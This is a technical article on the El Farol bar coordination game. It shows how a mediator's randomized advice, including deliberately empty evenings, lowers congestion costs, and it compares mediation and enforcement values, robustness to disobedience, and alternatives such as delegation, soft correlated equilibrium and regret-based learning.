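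Sending the ideal crowd is a bad choice. Each guest has a perfect evening, but three quarters of the town have to miss it, and keeping them at home requires an empty bar on 43 per cent of evenings. At the other extreme, the break-even crowd requires no empty evenings, because going is no better than staying at home, but it also saves nothing.

The average cost changes little near the best crowd. If a mediator sent the planner's crowd of 0.375, the average cost would be 0.809, only 0.012 above the minimum. Choosing p well matters more than choosing the exact crowd, because the advice fails if p is too low.

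### Why the mediator sends more people than a planner would

A planner stops at 0.375, where one more guest would harm the others as much as the guest would gain. For a mediator, sending one more person also reduces the temptation to go among those at home, because there are fewer of them and the larger crowd makes the pub slightly less attractive. The mediator can therefore leave the pub empty less often.

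This shows up in the expression that determines whether g is rising. Its second part contains Δ(x) − s2·x, the gain to one more guest minus the harm to the others, and a planner stops raising x when that difference reaches zero. The first part, Δ(x)², is still positive there, so the mediator gains by raising x further. At pub B, raising x from 0.375 to 0.459 increases the cost of an open evening from 0.719 to 0.733 but cuts the share of empty evenings from 32 to 24 per cent.

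Rewriting λ shows that it always lies beyond b/2, where the planner would stop if the ideal crowd and the size of the population set no limits:

λ = b/(1 + √[k/(b + k)]).

The square root is between 0 and 1, so λ is more than b/2 and less than b. The planner's share, y*, is b/2, raised to the ideal crowd if it is below that and cut to 1 if it is above 1. The mediator's share, x*, is λ with the same two limits, so x* is never below y*.

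The two shares can be equal, as they are at the dance hall, because the V has a sharp point. A planner adds a guest to an ideally filled bar only if the harm to the others, s2·c/s1, is below 1. The sign of the expression at the ideal crowd gives a higher threshold for the mediator, c/(c − 1), which is 2 when c is 2. At the dance hall the harm is 8.9, far above both thresholds, so planner and mediator both stop at 800 guests. At pub B it is 0.5, so both go past the ideal crowd. If the harm were between 1 and 2, only the planner would stop at the ideal crowd.

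At pub B, the best advice sends more people on each open evening than a planner would, but each person goes out less often, on about 35 per cent of evenings instead of 37.5 per cent. Because the mediator cannot compel anyone, the town's cost is 0.078 higher than under a planner. The empty evenings account for about 0.064 of this, and the larger crowds on the other evenings for about 0.014.

### The same answer from a drawing

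Rudov and colleagues derive the two-crowd rule geometrically, without assuming a V. Each possible crowd is a point, with its saving on the horizontal axis and its temptation on the vertical axis, and these points form a curve. A lottery over crowds corresponds to an average of points on the curve, so the lotteries fill the region inside a string pulled tight around it. The best advice corresponds to the rightmost point in this region that is on or below the horizontal axis.

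An empty bar is the point (0, 1 − c), directly below the origin. If an empty bar and a full one are both worse than home, and going costs exactly 1 at just two crowds in between, the best point lies on a line from the empty bar to a single other crowd, so the mediator needs only those two crowds. For the dance hall, the line runs from (0, −1) to (8/9, 1/9) and crosses the horizontal axis at a saving of 0.8. For the pub, it runs from (0, −1) to about (0.267, 0.314) and crosses at 0.203. Both savings match the theorem.

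The drawing covers any continuous cost curve that meets the conditions, and it allows lotteries over a whole range of crowd sizes, while Mitsche and colleagues consider lotteries over a finite number of sizes. But the theorem of Mitsche and colleagues also covers V-shaped cost curves for which a full bar is better than staying home, where the conditions of Rudov and colleagues fail.

Rudov and colleagues work through an example with a smooth curve, close to a rounded version of the V-shaped curve that Díaz and colleagues use. Expressed as the cost of going, the curve is at 2 when the bar is empty, 0 when half the town is there, and 2 when everyone is.

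| | V-shaped bar | Smooth bar |
|---|---|---|
| Share a planner sends | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Share the mediator sends | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Share of evenings the bar is empty | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Cost per player with the best advice | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Cost per player at the optimum | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With the smooth curve, the planner and the mediator both send more people than the ideal crowd, because the first few extra guests hardly make the evening worse. Rudov and colleagues prove that if such a curve has no corners, the mediator always sends strictly more people than a planner would. The two send equal numbers to the dance hall because the V has a sharp point at 800 guests, and the numbers would differ if the evening got worse more gradually around that point.

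The best advice may also leave out the empty bar if the cost curve has more ups and downs. For example, if a bar is pleasant at two separate crowd sizes and unpleasant in between, the mediator might do best by alternating between two non-empty crowds. The mediator would still need only two crowds to lower the total cost. Other aims may require three, according to Rudov and colleagues.

### A procedure to program

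The following steps give the best advice for any V-shaped bar in the large-population model.

1. Divide c, s1 and s2 by the cost of staying home, so that staying costs 1.
2. If c is 1 or less, no lottery beats the best Nash equilibrium. Tell everyone to go if s2·(1 − c/s1) is below 1. Otherwise give no advice. Stop here.
3. Calculate λ. Set x* to λ, but raise it to c/s1 if it is smaller than that and cut it to 1 if it is larger than 1.
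4. Calculate the cost of going, f = s2·(x* − c/s1), and the temptation, t = (1 − x*)·(1 − f).
5. Set p = t/(t + c − 1).
6. Each evening, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below p, tell everyone to stay.
7. Otherwise shuffle the list of names, tell the first x*·n of the n people to go, rounding to a whole number, and tell the rest to stay.

The mediator publishes x* and p but keeps each evening's draw secret, and gives each person only her own advice.

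To check the result, work out what each person expects. Someone who hears "go" knows that the bar is open, so going costs her f, which must be at most 1. If x* is below 1, someone who hears "stay" believes that the bar is empty with probability

q = p/[p + (1 − p)·(1 − x*)].

Going would cost her q·c + (1 − q)·f on average, and this must be at least 1.

| | Dance hall A | Pub B |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.759 | 0.459 |
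| Share sent on open evenings, x* | 0.889 | 0.459 |
| Probability of an empty evening, p | 0.100 | 0.239 |
| Cost of going for those who hear "go" | 0 | 0.419 |
| Chance of an empty bar for those who hear "stay", q | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| Cost of going for those who hear "stay" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Social cost per player | 0.200 | 0.797 |

Both conditions hold in both examples. People told to go strictly prefer to obey, but those told to stay are exactly indifferent because the procedure uses the smallest p that works. A cautious mediator can give those told to stay a definite reason to obey by raising p slightly. At pub B, raising p from 0.239 to 0.25 brings the average cost of going uninvited to 1.02, while the social cost rises only from 0.797 to 0.800.

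A small margin of this kind is also useful in a real town, where one person slightly changes the crowd. Suppose that 413 of the 900 people go to the pub on open evenings. The formula gives a p of 23.96 per cent. But the model counts a person who goes to the empty pub as part of the crowd, which lowers her cost from 2 to about 1.99, so p has to be at least 24.05 per cent to keep her at home. At the dance hall, an 801st guest would make the hall slightly more crowded for herself, so p could instead fall from 10 to 9.92 per cent. Both corrections shrink as the town grows, and Rudov and colleagues note that rules for finite towns approach the large-population rule in the same way.

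## How do the costs determine what advice can gain?

Going to an empty room costs 2 at both dance hall A and pub B, yet advice cuts the social cost by a factor of 5 at the dance hall and only 1.25 at the pub. The bars differ in how many people they suit and in how quickly crowding spoils the evening. To separate these effects, we write a for the ideal crowd c/s1 and describe each bar by a, c and s2. Once the crowd reaches a, the cost of going depends only on a and s2, so c measures only how bad an empty bar is.

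### Two thresholds for crowding

A planner stops at the ideal crowd once the harm done by one more guest, s2·a, exceeds 1. Each guest saves 1 by going at that crowd, so a larger crowd still increases the mediator's saving if 1 + (c − 1)·(1 − s2·a) is positive, or equivalently if the harm is below c/(c − 1). Since a is c/s1, the thresholds for s2 are s1/c for the planner and s1/(c − 1) for the mediator.

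| Crowding rate | Planner sends | Mediator sends | Range at dance hall A | Range at pub B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2 below s1/c | more than the ideal crowd | more than the ideal crowd | below 1.125 | below 4 |
| s2 between s1/c and s1/(c − 1) | the ideal crowd | more than the ideal crowd | 1.125 to 2.25 | 4 to 8 |
| s2 above s1/(c − 1) | the ideal crowd | the ideal crowd | above 2.25 | above 8 |

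The table excludes bars where crowding is so mild that the planner or the mediator sends everyone. The dance hall (s2 = 10) is well inside the top band, and the pub (s2 = 2) is in the lowest.

### Short formulas for steep crowding

In the top band, the mediator sends the ideal crowd on every open evening and the guests bear no cost. The theorem of Mitsche and colleagues then reduces to much shorter formulas, which their paper does not state. The probability of an empty evening is

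p = (1 − a)/(c − a).

Everyone stays home on an empty evening, and a share 1 − a stays home on an open one. The social cost per player is therefore

p + (1 − p)·(1 − a) = c(1 − a)/(c − a).

The planner's cost is 1 − a, so

EV = c/(c − a).

If f(1) is at least 1, the best equilibrium costs 1, and

MV = (c − a)/(c(1 − a)).

If f(1) is below 1, everyone goes in the best equilibrium, and multiplying by f(1) gives MV = s2·(c − a)/c instead.

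Because a/c equals 1/s1, EV can also be written as s1/(s1 − 1). At the dance hall that is 2.25/1.25, or 1.8, as before.

### Why a worse empty bar makes advice better

Suppose the dance hall keeps its ideal crowd of 8/9 and its crowding rate of 10, but the cost c of going to an empty hall changes. The slope s1 has to change with c to keep the ideal crowd at 8/9.

| Cost of an empty hall, c | s1 | Share of evenings empty | Cost per player with advice | MV | EV |
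|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.69 | 0.182 | 0.273 | 3.67 | 2.45 |
| 2 (dance hall A) | 2.25 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 5.00 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 0.027 | 0.135 | 7.40 | 1.22 |

Under the mediator's advice, the town does better when c, the cost of sitting in an empty hall, is higher. If everyone follows the advice, nobody ever sits in an empty hall, so c matters only as a deterrent to someone who is told to stay home and considers going anyway. She stays home if the chance that the hall is empty is at least 1/c. That chance must be at least two thirds when c is 1.5 but only one fifth when c is 5, so a higher c lets the mediator leave the hall empty on far fewer evenings. This helps the town because each empty evening costs it 1 per player, whatever the value of c.

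An owner could therefore help the town by switching off the heating in the empty hall, but only if people follow the advice, because anyone who misheard it would bear the higher cost.

With a and s2 fixed, changing c doesn't affect the best equilibrium or the optimum, but a higher c reduces the number of empty evenings the mediator needs for any given crowd. So whenever c is above 1, making the empty bar worse can only raise MV and lower EV, or leave both unchanged where everyone goes anyway. At pub B the gain is modest. If c rises from 1.5 to 5 while the ideal crowd stays at a quarter of the town, the cost with advice falls from 0.833 to 0.747. Whatever the value of c, the pub still has to leave most people at home on a good evening.

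Raising c with s1 fixed has a much larger effect, because it also makes the ideal crowd bigger. With s1 at 2.25, raising c from 1.5 to 2 lowers the dance hall's advised cost from 0.6 to 0.2. EV stays at 1.8, since it depends only on s1 in this band.

In the virus game of Díaz and colleagues, the probability of the dangerous plan is proportional to L^(−2/3), where L is the cost of infection. As at the bar, a higher cost lets the mediator use the threat less often. But players who follow the advice to go without inoculation can still be infected, and the others bear the cost of inoculation. The total cost therefore rises with L, whereas at the bar nobody who obeys suffers the threatened cost.

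### Faster crowding and smaller rooms

The next table varies the crowding rate and leaves c and s1 as they are in the two examples.

| Bar | s2 | Best equilibrium | Best advice | Optimum | MV | EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance hall | 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Dance hall | 2.25 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| Dance hall | 5 | 0.556 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 2.78 | 1.80 |
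| Dance hall A | 10 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 5.00 | 1.80 |
| Pub | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| Pub | 1.33 | 1 | 0.736 | 0.667 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Pub B | 2 | 1 | 0.797 | 0.719 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Pub | 8 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.750 | 1.17 | 1.14 |

Mitsche and colleagues plot MV and EV for the dance hall and report that both rise with s2 up to a certain point. Most of the rise in MV occurs because outcomes without a mediator get worse. From s2 = 2.25 onwards, the mediator gives the same advice at the same cost of 0.2, because nobody experiences the crowding under that advice. MV still rises from 1.25 to 5, and stops rising at s2 = 9, when a full hall is as bad as staying home.

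At the pub, MV rises and then falls as s2 increases. The cost of the best equilibrium peaks at 1 when s2 is 4/3, but the cost with advice keeps rising until s2 is 8, so MV drops from 1.36 to 1.17. More crowding therefore makes a mediator more valuable only while the equilibrium cost rises faster than the cost with advice.

The slope s1 affects the size of the ideal crowd. For c = 2 and s2 = 10, Mitsche and colleagues find that all three costs rise with s1, while EV falls. MV peaks where the equilibrium cost stops rising. By the short formulas, that peak is at s1 = 20/9 (about 2.22), where MV is 5.5. Dance hall A, with an s1 of 2.25, is just past it. At s1 = 4, the bar suits only half the town, and MV falls to 1.5 and EV to 1.33. With more people left out, the mediator has more people to deter and needs more empty evenings, and fewer people enjoy the bar on the open evenings.

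### When everyone goes anyway

Advice gains nothing at the dance hall when s2 is below about 1.52. In that range λ is above 1, so the best rule is to send all 900 people every evening, and they would all go without being told.

Advice can still help at some bars where everyone would go without it. When s2 is 5, a full hall costs each guest 0.556, which is better than staying home, but the mediator can cut the average to 0.2 by leaving 100 people out. To see when this is worthwhile, suppose the mediator starts from a full bar and leaves out a very small share δ of the town:

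- The remaining guests gain s2·δ from the extra space.
- The people left out lose Δ(1)·δ, where Δ(1) = 1 − f(1) is what each guest saves by going to a full bar.
- To keep them at home, the mediator needs a share δ·Δ(1)/(c − 1) of evenings to be empty, and each empty evening costs the town Δ(1) per player.

Leaving people out therefore helps if s2 − Δ(1) is greater than Δ(1)²/(c − 1). At the dance hall with s2 = 5, the left side is 4.56 and the right side is 0.20. The inequality fails when crowding is mild, or when the cost of an empty bar is so close to the cost of staying home that deterring people takes too many empty evenings.

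The town can fall short of its optimum even when MV is 1. When s2 is 1.5, a planner would send 800 people, at an average cost of 0.111. A mediator could also send 800, but the empty evenings needed to keep the others at home would raise the average cost to 0.2. Sending everyone has an average cost of 0.167, so the mediator does that, and EV is 1.5.

### Ratios without a limit

Mitsche and colleagues show that neither MV nor EV has an upper limit. They use two families of bars that depend on a small positive number ε. In both, the ideal crowd is 1 − ε and the crowding rate is 1/ε, so the bar is best when almost everyone goes, but as bad as staying home when everyone does. The best equilibrium costs 1 and the optimum costs ε in both families, which differ only in the cost of an empty bar.

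| c | ε | Cost with advice | MV | EV | Saved by advice | Further saving from compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + ε | 0.1 | 0.175 | 5.7 | 1.75 | 0.825 | 0.075 |
| 2 + ε | 0.01 | 0.0197 | 50.7 | 1.97 | 0.980 | 0.0097 |
| 2 + ε | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 501 | 2.00 | 0.998 | 0.0010 |
| 1 + ε | 0.1 | 0.548 | 1.83 | 5.5 | 0.452 | 0.448 |
| 1 + ε | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1.98 | 50.5 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 1 + ε | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 2.00 | 500 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |

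When c is 2 + ε, going to an empty bar is about twice as bad as staying home. Only a share ε of the town has to stay home on an open evening, and deterring so few people requires the bar to be empty on only about a share ε of evenings. The people who stay home on open evenings and the empty evenings each add about ε to the average cost per player, for a total of about 2ε. So MV grows without limit as ε shrinks, while EV tends to 2.

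When c is 1 + ε, an empty bar is barely worse than home and hardly frightens anyone. The share of people to deter shrinks with ε, but so does the threat, and the mediator ends up leaving the bar empty on about half of all evenings. The town then bears a cost of about 0.5 that a planner would almost entirely avoid. EV grows without limit and MV tends to 2. (The printed proof has √(1 − ε²) in the guests' cost where the theorem gives √(1 + ε²), but the limit is the same.)

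The limit of 2 in both results depends on the particular costs chosen. For any fixed c above 1, EV tends to c/(c − 1) as the ideal crowd approaches the whole town and s2 grows as above, so with c = 5 it would tend to 1.25. In the other family, replacing 1 + ε with 1 + 3ε would make MV tend to 4.

For any V-shaped bar with c above 1, EV cannot exceed c/(c − 1). Suppose the mediator sends the planner's crowd on open evenings. Let W be the planner's saving and t the temptation at that crowd, so the optimal cost is 1 − W. The empty evenings add p·W to this cost. From the formula for p, p is at most t/(c − 1), and t is at most 1 − W because no guest can save more than 1. Since W is also at most 1, the added cost is at most (1 − W)/(c − 1), or 1/(c − 1) times the optimal cost. The best advice does at least as well as this rule, so the bound on EV follows. EV can therefore be very large only if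 an empty bar is hardly worse than home, or no worse at all.

Both ratios can mislead because they divide by costs that may be close to zero. When c is 2 + ε, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies MV by ten, but the saving from advice rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. At ε = 0.001, an EV of 2 means that compulsion would halve the cost, but this would save only a thousandth of the cost of an evening at home. When c is 1 + ε, an MV of only 2 means that advice saves each player half the cost of an evening at home.

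If going and staying each cost an extra 0.1, say because everyone pays a weekly subscription, MV and EV could no longer exceed 11 in either family.

Such a charge does not affect the share of the planner's saving that advice achieves. That share is 90 per cent at dance hall A and 72 per cent at pub B. As ε shrinks, it tends to 100 per cent when c is 2 + ε and to 50 per cent when c is 1 + ε.

MV also jumps at the end of the range. It can be arbitrarily large when the ideal crowd is just short of the whole town, but it would be 1 if the ideal crowd were exactly the whole town, because everyone would then go at no cost.

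### How other games compare

Unlimited ratios are common in game theory. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that MV has no upper limit for two-player games once one player has three options instead of two. They define the MV and EV of a class of games as the least upper bound over all games in the class, so a large value describes the worst case and may not be typical. The values below are also least upper bounds, and some differ from those that Mitsche and colleagues quote.

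| Game | Unit | Worst-case MV | Worst-case EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped bar | costs | no limit | no limit |
| Linear congestion games | costs | between 1.056 and 1.577 | 1.577 |
| Virus inoculation, n players | costs | grows like (n/L)^(1/3) | bounded |
| Ranking games, n players | payoffs | n − 1 | n − 1 |

In a linear congestion game, players choose among facilities whose costs either rise linearly with the number of users or stay constant. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, prove that such a game always has a Nash equilibrium that costs at most 1.6 times the optimum. They also construct games in which the ratio approaches 1.577 as the number of players grows. Each player in these games has an option that is best whatever the others do, so no mediator can change what the players choose, which means that MV is 1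 and EV accounts for the whole gap between the equilibrium and the optimum.

Mitsche and colleagues therefore give a range of 1.577 to 1.6 for EV. However, *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* (Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues, 2010) had already lowered the upper limit to 1 + 1/√3 (about 1.577), which matches the constructed games and leaves no gap between the limits.

The limit of 1.015 on MV is also wrong. The three-person bar with linear costs already exceeds it, and dividing the two worst cases would now give exactly 1. The results of Caragiannis and colleagues do imply that MV is at most 1.577, since the best advice cannot cost less than the optimum.

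For virus inoculation, the values quoted by Mitsche and colleagues agree with the original analysis. Díaz and colleagues give a total cost proportional to n in pure Nash equilibria, and to n^(2/3)·L^(1/3) both with advice and at the optimum. The ratio of these costs, MV, grows like (n/L)^(1/3), so a grid with a thousand times as many players has an MV about ten times as large. As at the bar with c = 2 + ε, MV grows because the advised cost per player shrinks towards zero, while the saving per player levels off.

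In *Ranking Games*, Brandt, Fischer and colleagues (2008) study games whose outcome is an order of finish. Each player gets a payoff of 1 for coming first and 0 for coming last, and some players may value second place as much as first. With n players, the total payoff lies between 1 and n − 1, so neither MV nor EV can exceed n − 1. For each ratio, they construct games that reach or approach this limit when n is at least 3. For MV with three players, this requires at least one player to have more than two options. No single game can have both ratios at n − 1, because their product is also at most n − 1.

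In the three-player example for MV, the mediator tosses one coin to coordinate two players and another to advise the third. This raises the total payoff from 1 to 2. Without the shared coin, the first two would sometimes fail to match, and the third could gain from these mismatches by switching to another option.

These worst-case ratios stay the same when payoffs are converted to costs, unlike most payoff ratios. If each player's cost is 1 minus her payoff, total costs also lie between 1 and n − 1, and the same extreme games give the same limits.

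## How much depends on the mediator's powers and on the model's assumptions?

The best advice leaves people told to stay home indifferent between staying and going, so a mediator needs a safety margin. The size of that margin depends on how many people disobey.

### A few people who ignore the advice

Suppose one in ten of the people told to stay away from dance hall A goes anyway. On open evenings, which are nine in ten, 810 people come instead of 800, and the crowding costs each guest 0.11. On evenings when the hall should be empty, 90 people come. The average cost per player rises from 0.200 to 0.288, although only 10 of the 900 players ignore the advice on most evenings.

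When some people disobey, others have more reason to disobey too. The 90 people in the hall keep one another company, which lowers the cost of going that evening from 2 to about 1.78. Someone who hears "stay" still thinks the hall is as likely to be open as not, so her average cost of going is about (1.78 + 0.11)/2 = 0.94, which is less than the cost of staying home.

A higher p, the probability of an empty evening, protects against this up to a point. The last column of the table shows what share of the people told to stay home can go anyway before the rest of them would do better to go too.

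| Bar | p | Cost per player if all obey | Disobedience it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance hall A | 0.100 | 0.200 | none |
| Dance hall A | 0.120 | 0.218 | 13.8% |
| Pub B | 0.239 | 0.797 | none |
| Pub B | 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.9% |
| Pub B | 0.320 | 0.818 | 4.9% |

The pub is far more fragile than the dance hall because each additional person improves it more (s1 is 8, compared with 2.25). With p at 0.25, about nine people in an otherwise empty pub would use up the margin. A mediator who expects some disobedience at a place like this has to give up a noticeable part of the gain in advance.

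### Keeping the draw honest and secret

A mediator who has just drawn an empty evening has a reason to ignore the draw, because sending 800 people to the dance hall would cut that evening's cost from 1 to 0.11 per player. No one would notice, since each person hears only "go" or "stay". But if people expect the mediator to do this every time, "stay" no longer suggests an empty hall, and everyone who hears it goes. The result is 890 guests and a cost of 1. The advice therefore works only if the mediator is committed to following the published rule, even when it draws an empty evening.

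People can check this over time. If p is 0.1, the chance of fifty evenings in a row without an empty one is only about 1 in 200. A simpler safeguard is to seal each evening's random number and open it the next morning. The draws are independent, so seeing yesterday's number doesn't help anyone predict tonight's.

Suppose each person compares advice with one neighbour before deciding. On an open evening, about 89 of the 100 people told to stay will find that their neighbour was told to go, so they will know that the hall is open and go too. That makes 889 guests, each with a cost of 0.99, so one conversation per person removes almost all the benefit of the advice. If both neighbours were told to stay, the chance that the hall is empty is 90 per cent, and they stay home.

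The mediator can fix this by giving the same advice to people who talk to each other, so that a couple or a household counts as one player. That works for small, known groups. It fails if people post their advice where everyone can read it, or if they can look through the hall's window before deciding, which breaks the model's assumption that everyone decides at the same time.

Even with honest and secret advice, everyone staying home is an equilibrium, because nobody wants to go alone. Going to the dance hall is worthwhile only if more than half of the 800 people told to go trust the advice. At the pub, it is enough for 113 of the 413 people told to go to trust it.

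### Accepting advice before seeing it

A mediator might ask for more commitment from the players. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, each player decides whether to accept the advice before seeing it. A player who accepts must follow the advice, and one who refuses chooses an action without seeing it. *The power of mediators* (2025) calls this power to bind players "somewhat unnatural".

At the bar, this power gains nothing. Using the earlier notation, in which Δ(x) is what a guest saves by going when a share x goes:

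- Accepting saves W = E[x·Δ(x)], always staying home saves 0, and always going saves E[Δ(x)].
- She accepts if W ≥ 0 and W ≥ E[Δ(x)], and the second condition is the same as E[(1 − x)·Δ(x)] ≤ 0.

These are the same as the two obedience conditions, because a player with two options can disobey "stay" only by going. If she always goes, she disobeys on the evenings when the mediator would have told her to stay, and on the other evenings she does what the mediator would have told her anyway.

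Binding players to the mediator's advice can help when they have more options. *Coarse correlated equilibria in an abatement game*, by Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta, studies nations deciding how much to cut pollution. Ordinary advice cannot improve on the game's Nash equilibrium, but advice that nations commit to follow before hearing it can. The best such scheme is a lottery over only two combinations of choices.

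Ferenc Forgó (2010), in *A generalization of correlated equilibrium*, proposed a different arrangement called *soft correlated equilibrium*, in which a player can either follow the recommendation blindly or choose any action except the recommended one. With only two actions, a player who refuses to follow must do the opposite of what she is advised every time, which is much worse for her than being free to choose.

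At the dance hall, this is enough to reach the social optimum. The mediator sends 800 people every evening. Someone who accepts stays home one evening in nine, at an average cost of 1/9. Someone who refuses has to stay home on the eight evenings in nine when she is invited, at an average cost of 8/9. So everyone accepts, and the mediator never has to leave the hall empty.

At pub B, the same plan fails because most people are told to stay home, and anyone who refuses that advice has a pleasant evening out. If the mediator sends the optimal 37.5 per cent, the average cost of accepting the advice is 0.719, compared with 0.531 for refusing it. The mediator can still reduce the cost from 0.797 under ordinary advice to 0.745 by sending 46 per cent and leaving the pub empty on about 4 per cent of evenings.

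In *On the enforcement value of soft correlated equilibrium*, Forgó (2017) later measured the scheme in games where people choose between two places and payoffs change linearly with the number of users. The worst-case EV is 1 when payoffs never fall as a place fills up, at most about 1.27 when they never rise, and 2 in a mixed class that includes the prisoners' dilemma. So the scheme can fall well short of the optimum even with only two options. It also needs a doorman who turns people away on exactly the evenings when the mediator wanted them to come, and a town with such a doorman could simply admit the right 800.

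### A mediator who acts for people

Some mediators choose for anyone who hands over her decision, and their plan for these users may depend on who has refused. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this type of mediator. *Learning When to Take Advice* (2012) contrasts it with ordinary advice, because users agree to the mediator's action before they know what it is.

*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, gives an example about computing jobs that also works for a bar. Going carries no penalty unless all n people come, in which case each gets a penalty of 1. Staying home carries a penalty slightly above 1. Going is therefore better whatever the others do, so everyone goes, the penalties total n, and ordinary advice cannot change that. But suppose everyone delegates the decision to the mediator, who picks one person at random to stay home.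 The total falls to just over 1. If anyone refuses to delegate, the mediator sends all the others to the bar. The refuser's penalty is then at least 1, far more than the average penalty from delegating, so nobody refuses.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that such a mediator can reach the social optimum in any game that treats all players alike, even if groups can refuse together. The proof for a single refuser is short. Any finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same mixed strategy. If everyone delegates, the mediator assigns the roles of the optimal plan at random. If someone refuses, it threatens to play that equilibrium for the others. The refuser can then do no better than the equilibrium cost, which is at least the optimal cost per player, so she has no reason to refuse.

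Mitsche and colleagues left open how much these stronger mediators could achieve at a V-shaped bar. The following argument, which is not in their paper, suggests that these mediators could close the gap completely.

Suppose the mediator threatens to empty the bar if anyone refuses to delegate. A refuser can then stay home at a cost of 1 or go alone at a cost of c. At dance hall A and pub B, she would do better to stay home, but her cost of 1 would exceed the average cost of delegating, which is 0.11 at the dance hall and 0.72 at the pub. So everyone delegates and EV falls to 1. The threat can fail when c is below 1. At the pub with c = 0.5, s1 = 2 and s2 = 2, a refuser could go alone at a cost of 0.5, less than the 0.72 she would bear by delegating. There the mediator should threaten to send everyone instead. A refuser would then stay home at a cost of 1 to avoid the crowd. If even a full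 bar is better than home, she would go and bear a cost of f(1), which is still no less than the optimal cost.

The threat is fragile because it punishes the whole town for one person's choice. If each of the 900 people forgets to delegate one evening in a thousand, someone forgets on 59 per cent of evenings, and the dance hall would be empty on those evenings. The average cost would be about 0.64, more than three times the cost with ordinary advice. One spiteful person could close the hall for good. Once someone has refused, emptying the hall only does harm, so the mediator is again tempted to break the rule.

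Tolerating a few refusals creates a new problem. Suppose the mediator empties the hall only if more than 45 people refuse. Up to that number, people who refuse can go every evening without penalty, while the mediator keeps 100 of the others at home to make room for them. Refusing is therefore a good idea only if at most 45 people do it, so deciding who gets to ignore the mediator is itself an El Farol problem with a step-shaped payoff.

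The guarantee that a mediator can reach the optimum also depends on the players being alike. Davis and colleagues study computing jobs of different sizes. Swapping two of these jobs changes the total delay, so the mediator is less free to share out the unpleasant roles. With two jobs and delays proportional to load, the total delay under the best mediator can be about 21 per cent above the optimum. With more jobs, the worst case is known only to be at most 2.618 times the optimum. If delays can rise with load in any pattern, the mediator's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of the best Nash equilibrium.

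### Advice that makes things worse

So far we have assumed a competent mediator who wants to lower the town's cost. Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues (2014) study the opposite case in *The Price of Mediation*. They define the *price of mediation* as the cost of the worst advice that people would still follow, divided by the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium.

One of their examples can be pictured as three people choosing among ten bars. Each person loses 1 if all three pick the same bar, and nothing otherwise. If they choose at random, they all pick the same bar once in 100 evenings, and that is the worst Nash equilibrium. Suppose a mediator instead sends all three to the same bar once in 28 evenings, and otherwise sends two to one bar and the third to another, always choosing people and bars at random. A person who follows the advice has a 1 in 28 chance of a loss. If she picks a different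 bar, she has the same chance of joining the other two there. She gains nothing by disobeying, so she follows the advice, even though it makes losses 3.6 times as common as choosing at random. The risk of disobeying keeps people following this harmful advice, as it does with the useful advice at the dance hall.

For two players with two options each and nonnegative costs, the ratio is always below 2 but can come as close to it as one likes. With more players or more options it has no limit. When people choose among places that get no better as they fill up, the limit depends on how the cost rises:

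| How cost rises with the number of users | Price of mediation |
|---|---|
| In a straight line | 1 |
| Ever more slowly | at most 4 |
| As a polynomial of degree s | can grow exponentially with s |
| In any pattern, n players and m places | at most mⁿ⁻¹ |

In the large-population model, the ratio is 1 for every V-shaped bar. Anyone can stay home at a cost of 1, so people will not follow advice with an average cost above 1. The worst Nash equilibrium also costs 1, unless the bar is better than home both when empty and when full. In that case, everyone goes in every equilibrium, and no advice that people would follow can change this.

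That is a weak guarantee, because the town may have been doing better than its worst equilibrium. When s2 is 5, a full dance hall costs each guest 0.556. If a mediator tells everyone to stay home every evening, each person's cost rises to 1, but they will still obey because going alone costs 2.

Bradonjić and colleagues also mention self-interested mediators, and the bar's owner could be one. An owner who wants as many guests as possible would send the break-even crowd of 890 every evening. No advice that people follow can bring in more on average, because guests would be worse off than at home. With 890 guests, the townspeople would have no reason to disobey, but they would gain nothing from the bar. The best advice for the town brings in only 720 people per evening on average, so the owner and the town would want very different mediators.

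### Doing without a mediator

Players might avoid the problem of trust by replacing the mediator with an exchange of messages. Mitsche and colleagues report that Ittai Abraham and co-authors described a procedure for doing this, which works even if a constant fraction of the players are malicious or large coalitions try to cheat. The hard part is making a joint random draw while each player learns only her own part of it. Cryptographers do this by splitting secrets into pieces so that no small group can reconstruct the whole.

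Such a procedure carries out whatever rule the players give it. They still have to agree on p and x* beforehand, and if they agree on a poor rule, they do no better than they would with a mediator who used it. It also doesn't stop neighbours from comparing their advice afterwards.

Learning can produce a correlated equilibrium without any agreement. A player's *regret* is the amount by which her average cost would have been lower if she had always gone or always stayed home. Learning rules that drive regret to zero are called Hannan consistent, and *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) explains that they lead to coarse correlated equilibrium when every player uses them. At the bar, coarse and ordinary correlated equilibria coincide, so these simple rules are enough to reach a correlated equilibrium. For games with more options, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell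 published a rule in 2000 that tracks regret separately for each action the player has used. If everyone follows it, the long-run record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

The record may approach any part of that set. At the dance hall, the set includes the mediator's best rule, with a cost of 0.2, and the empty hall, with a cost of 1. A person has no regret if neither always going nor always staying home would have served her better, and this is true in both cases. To match the best rule, the learners would have to leave the hall empty on one evening in ten, and none of them gains by helping to arrange that.

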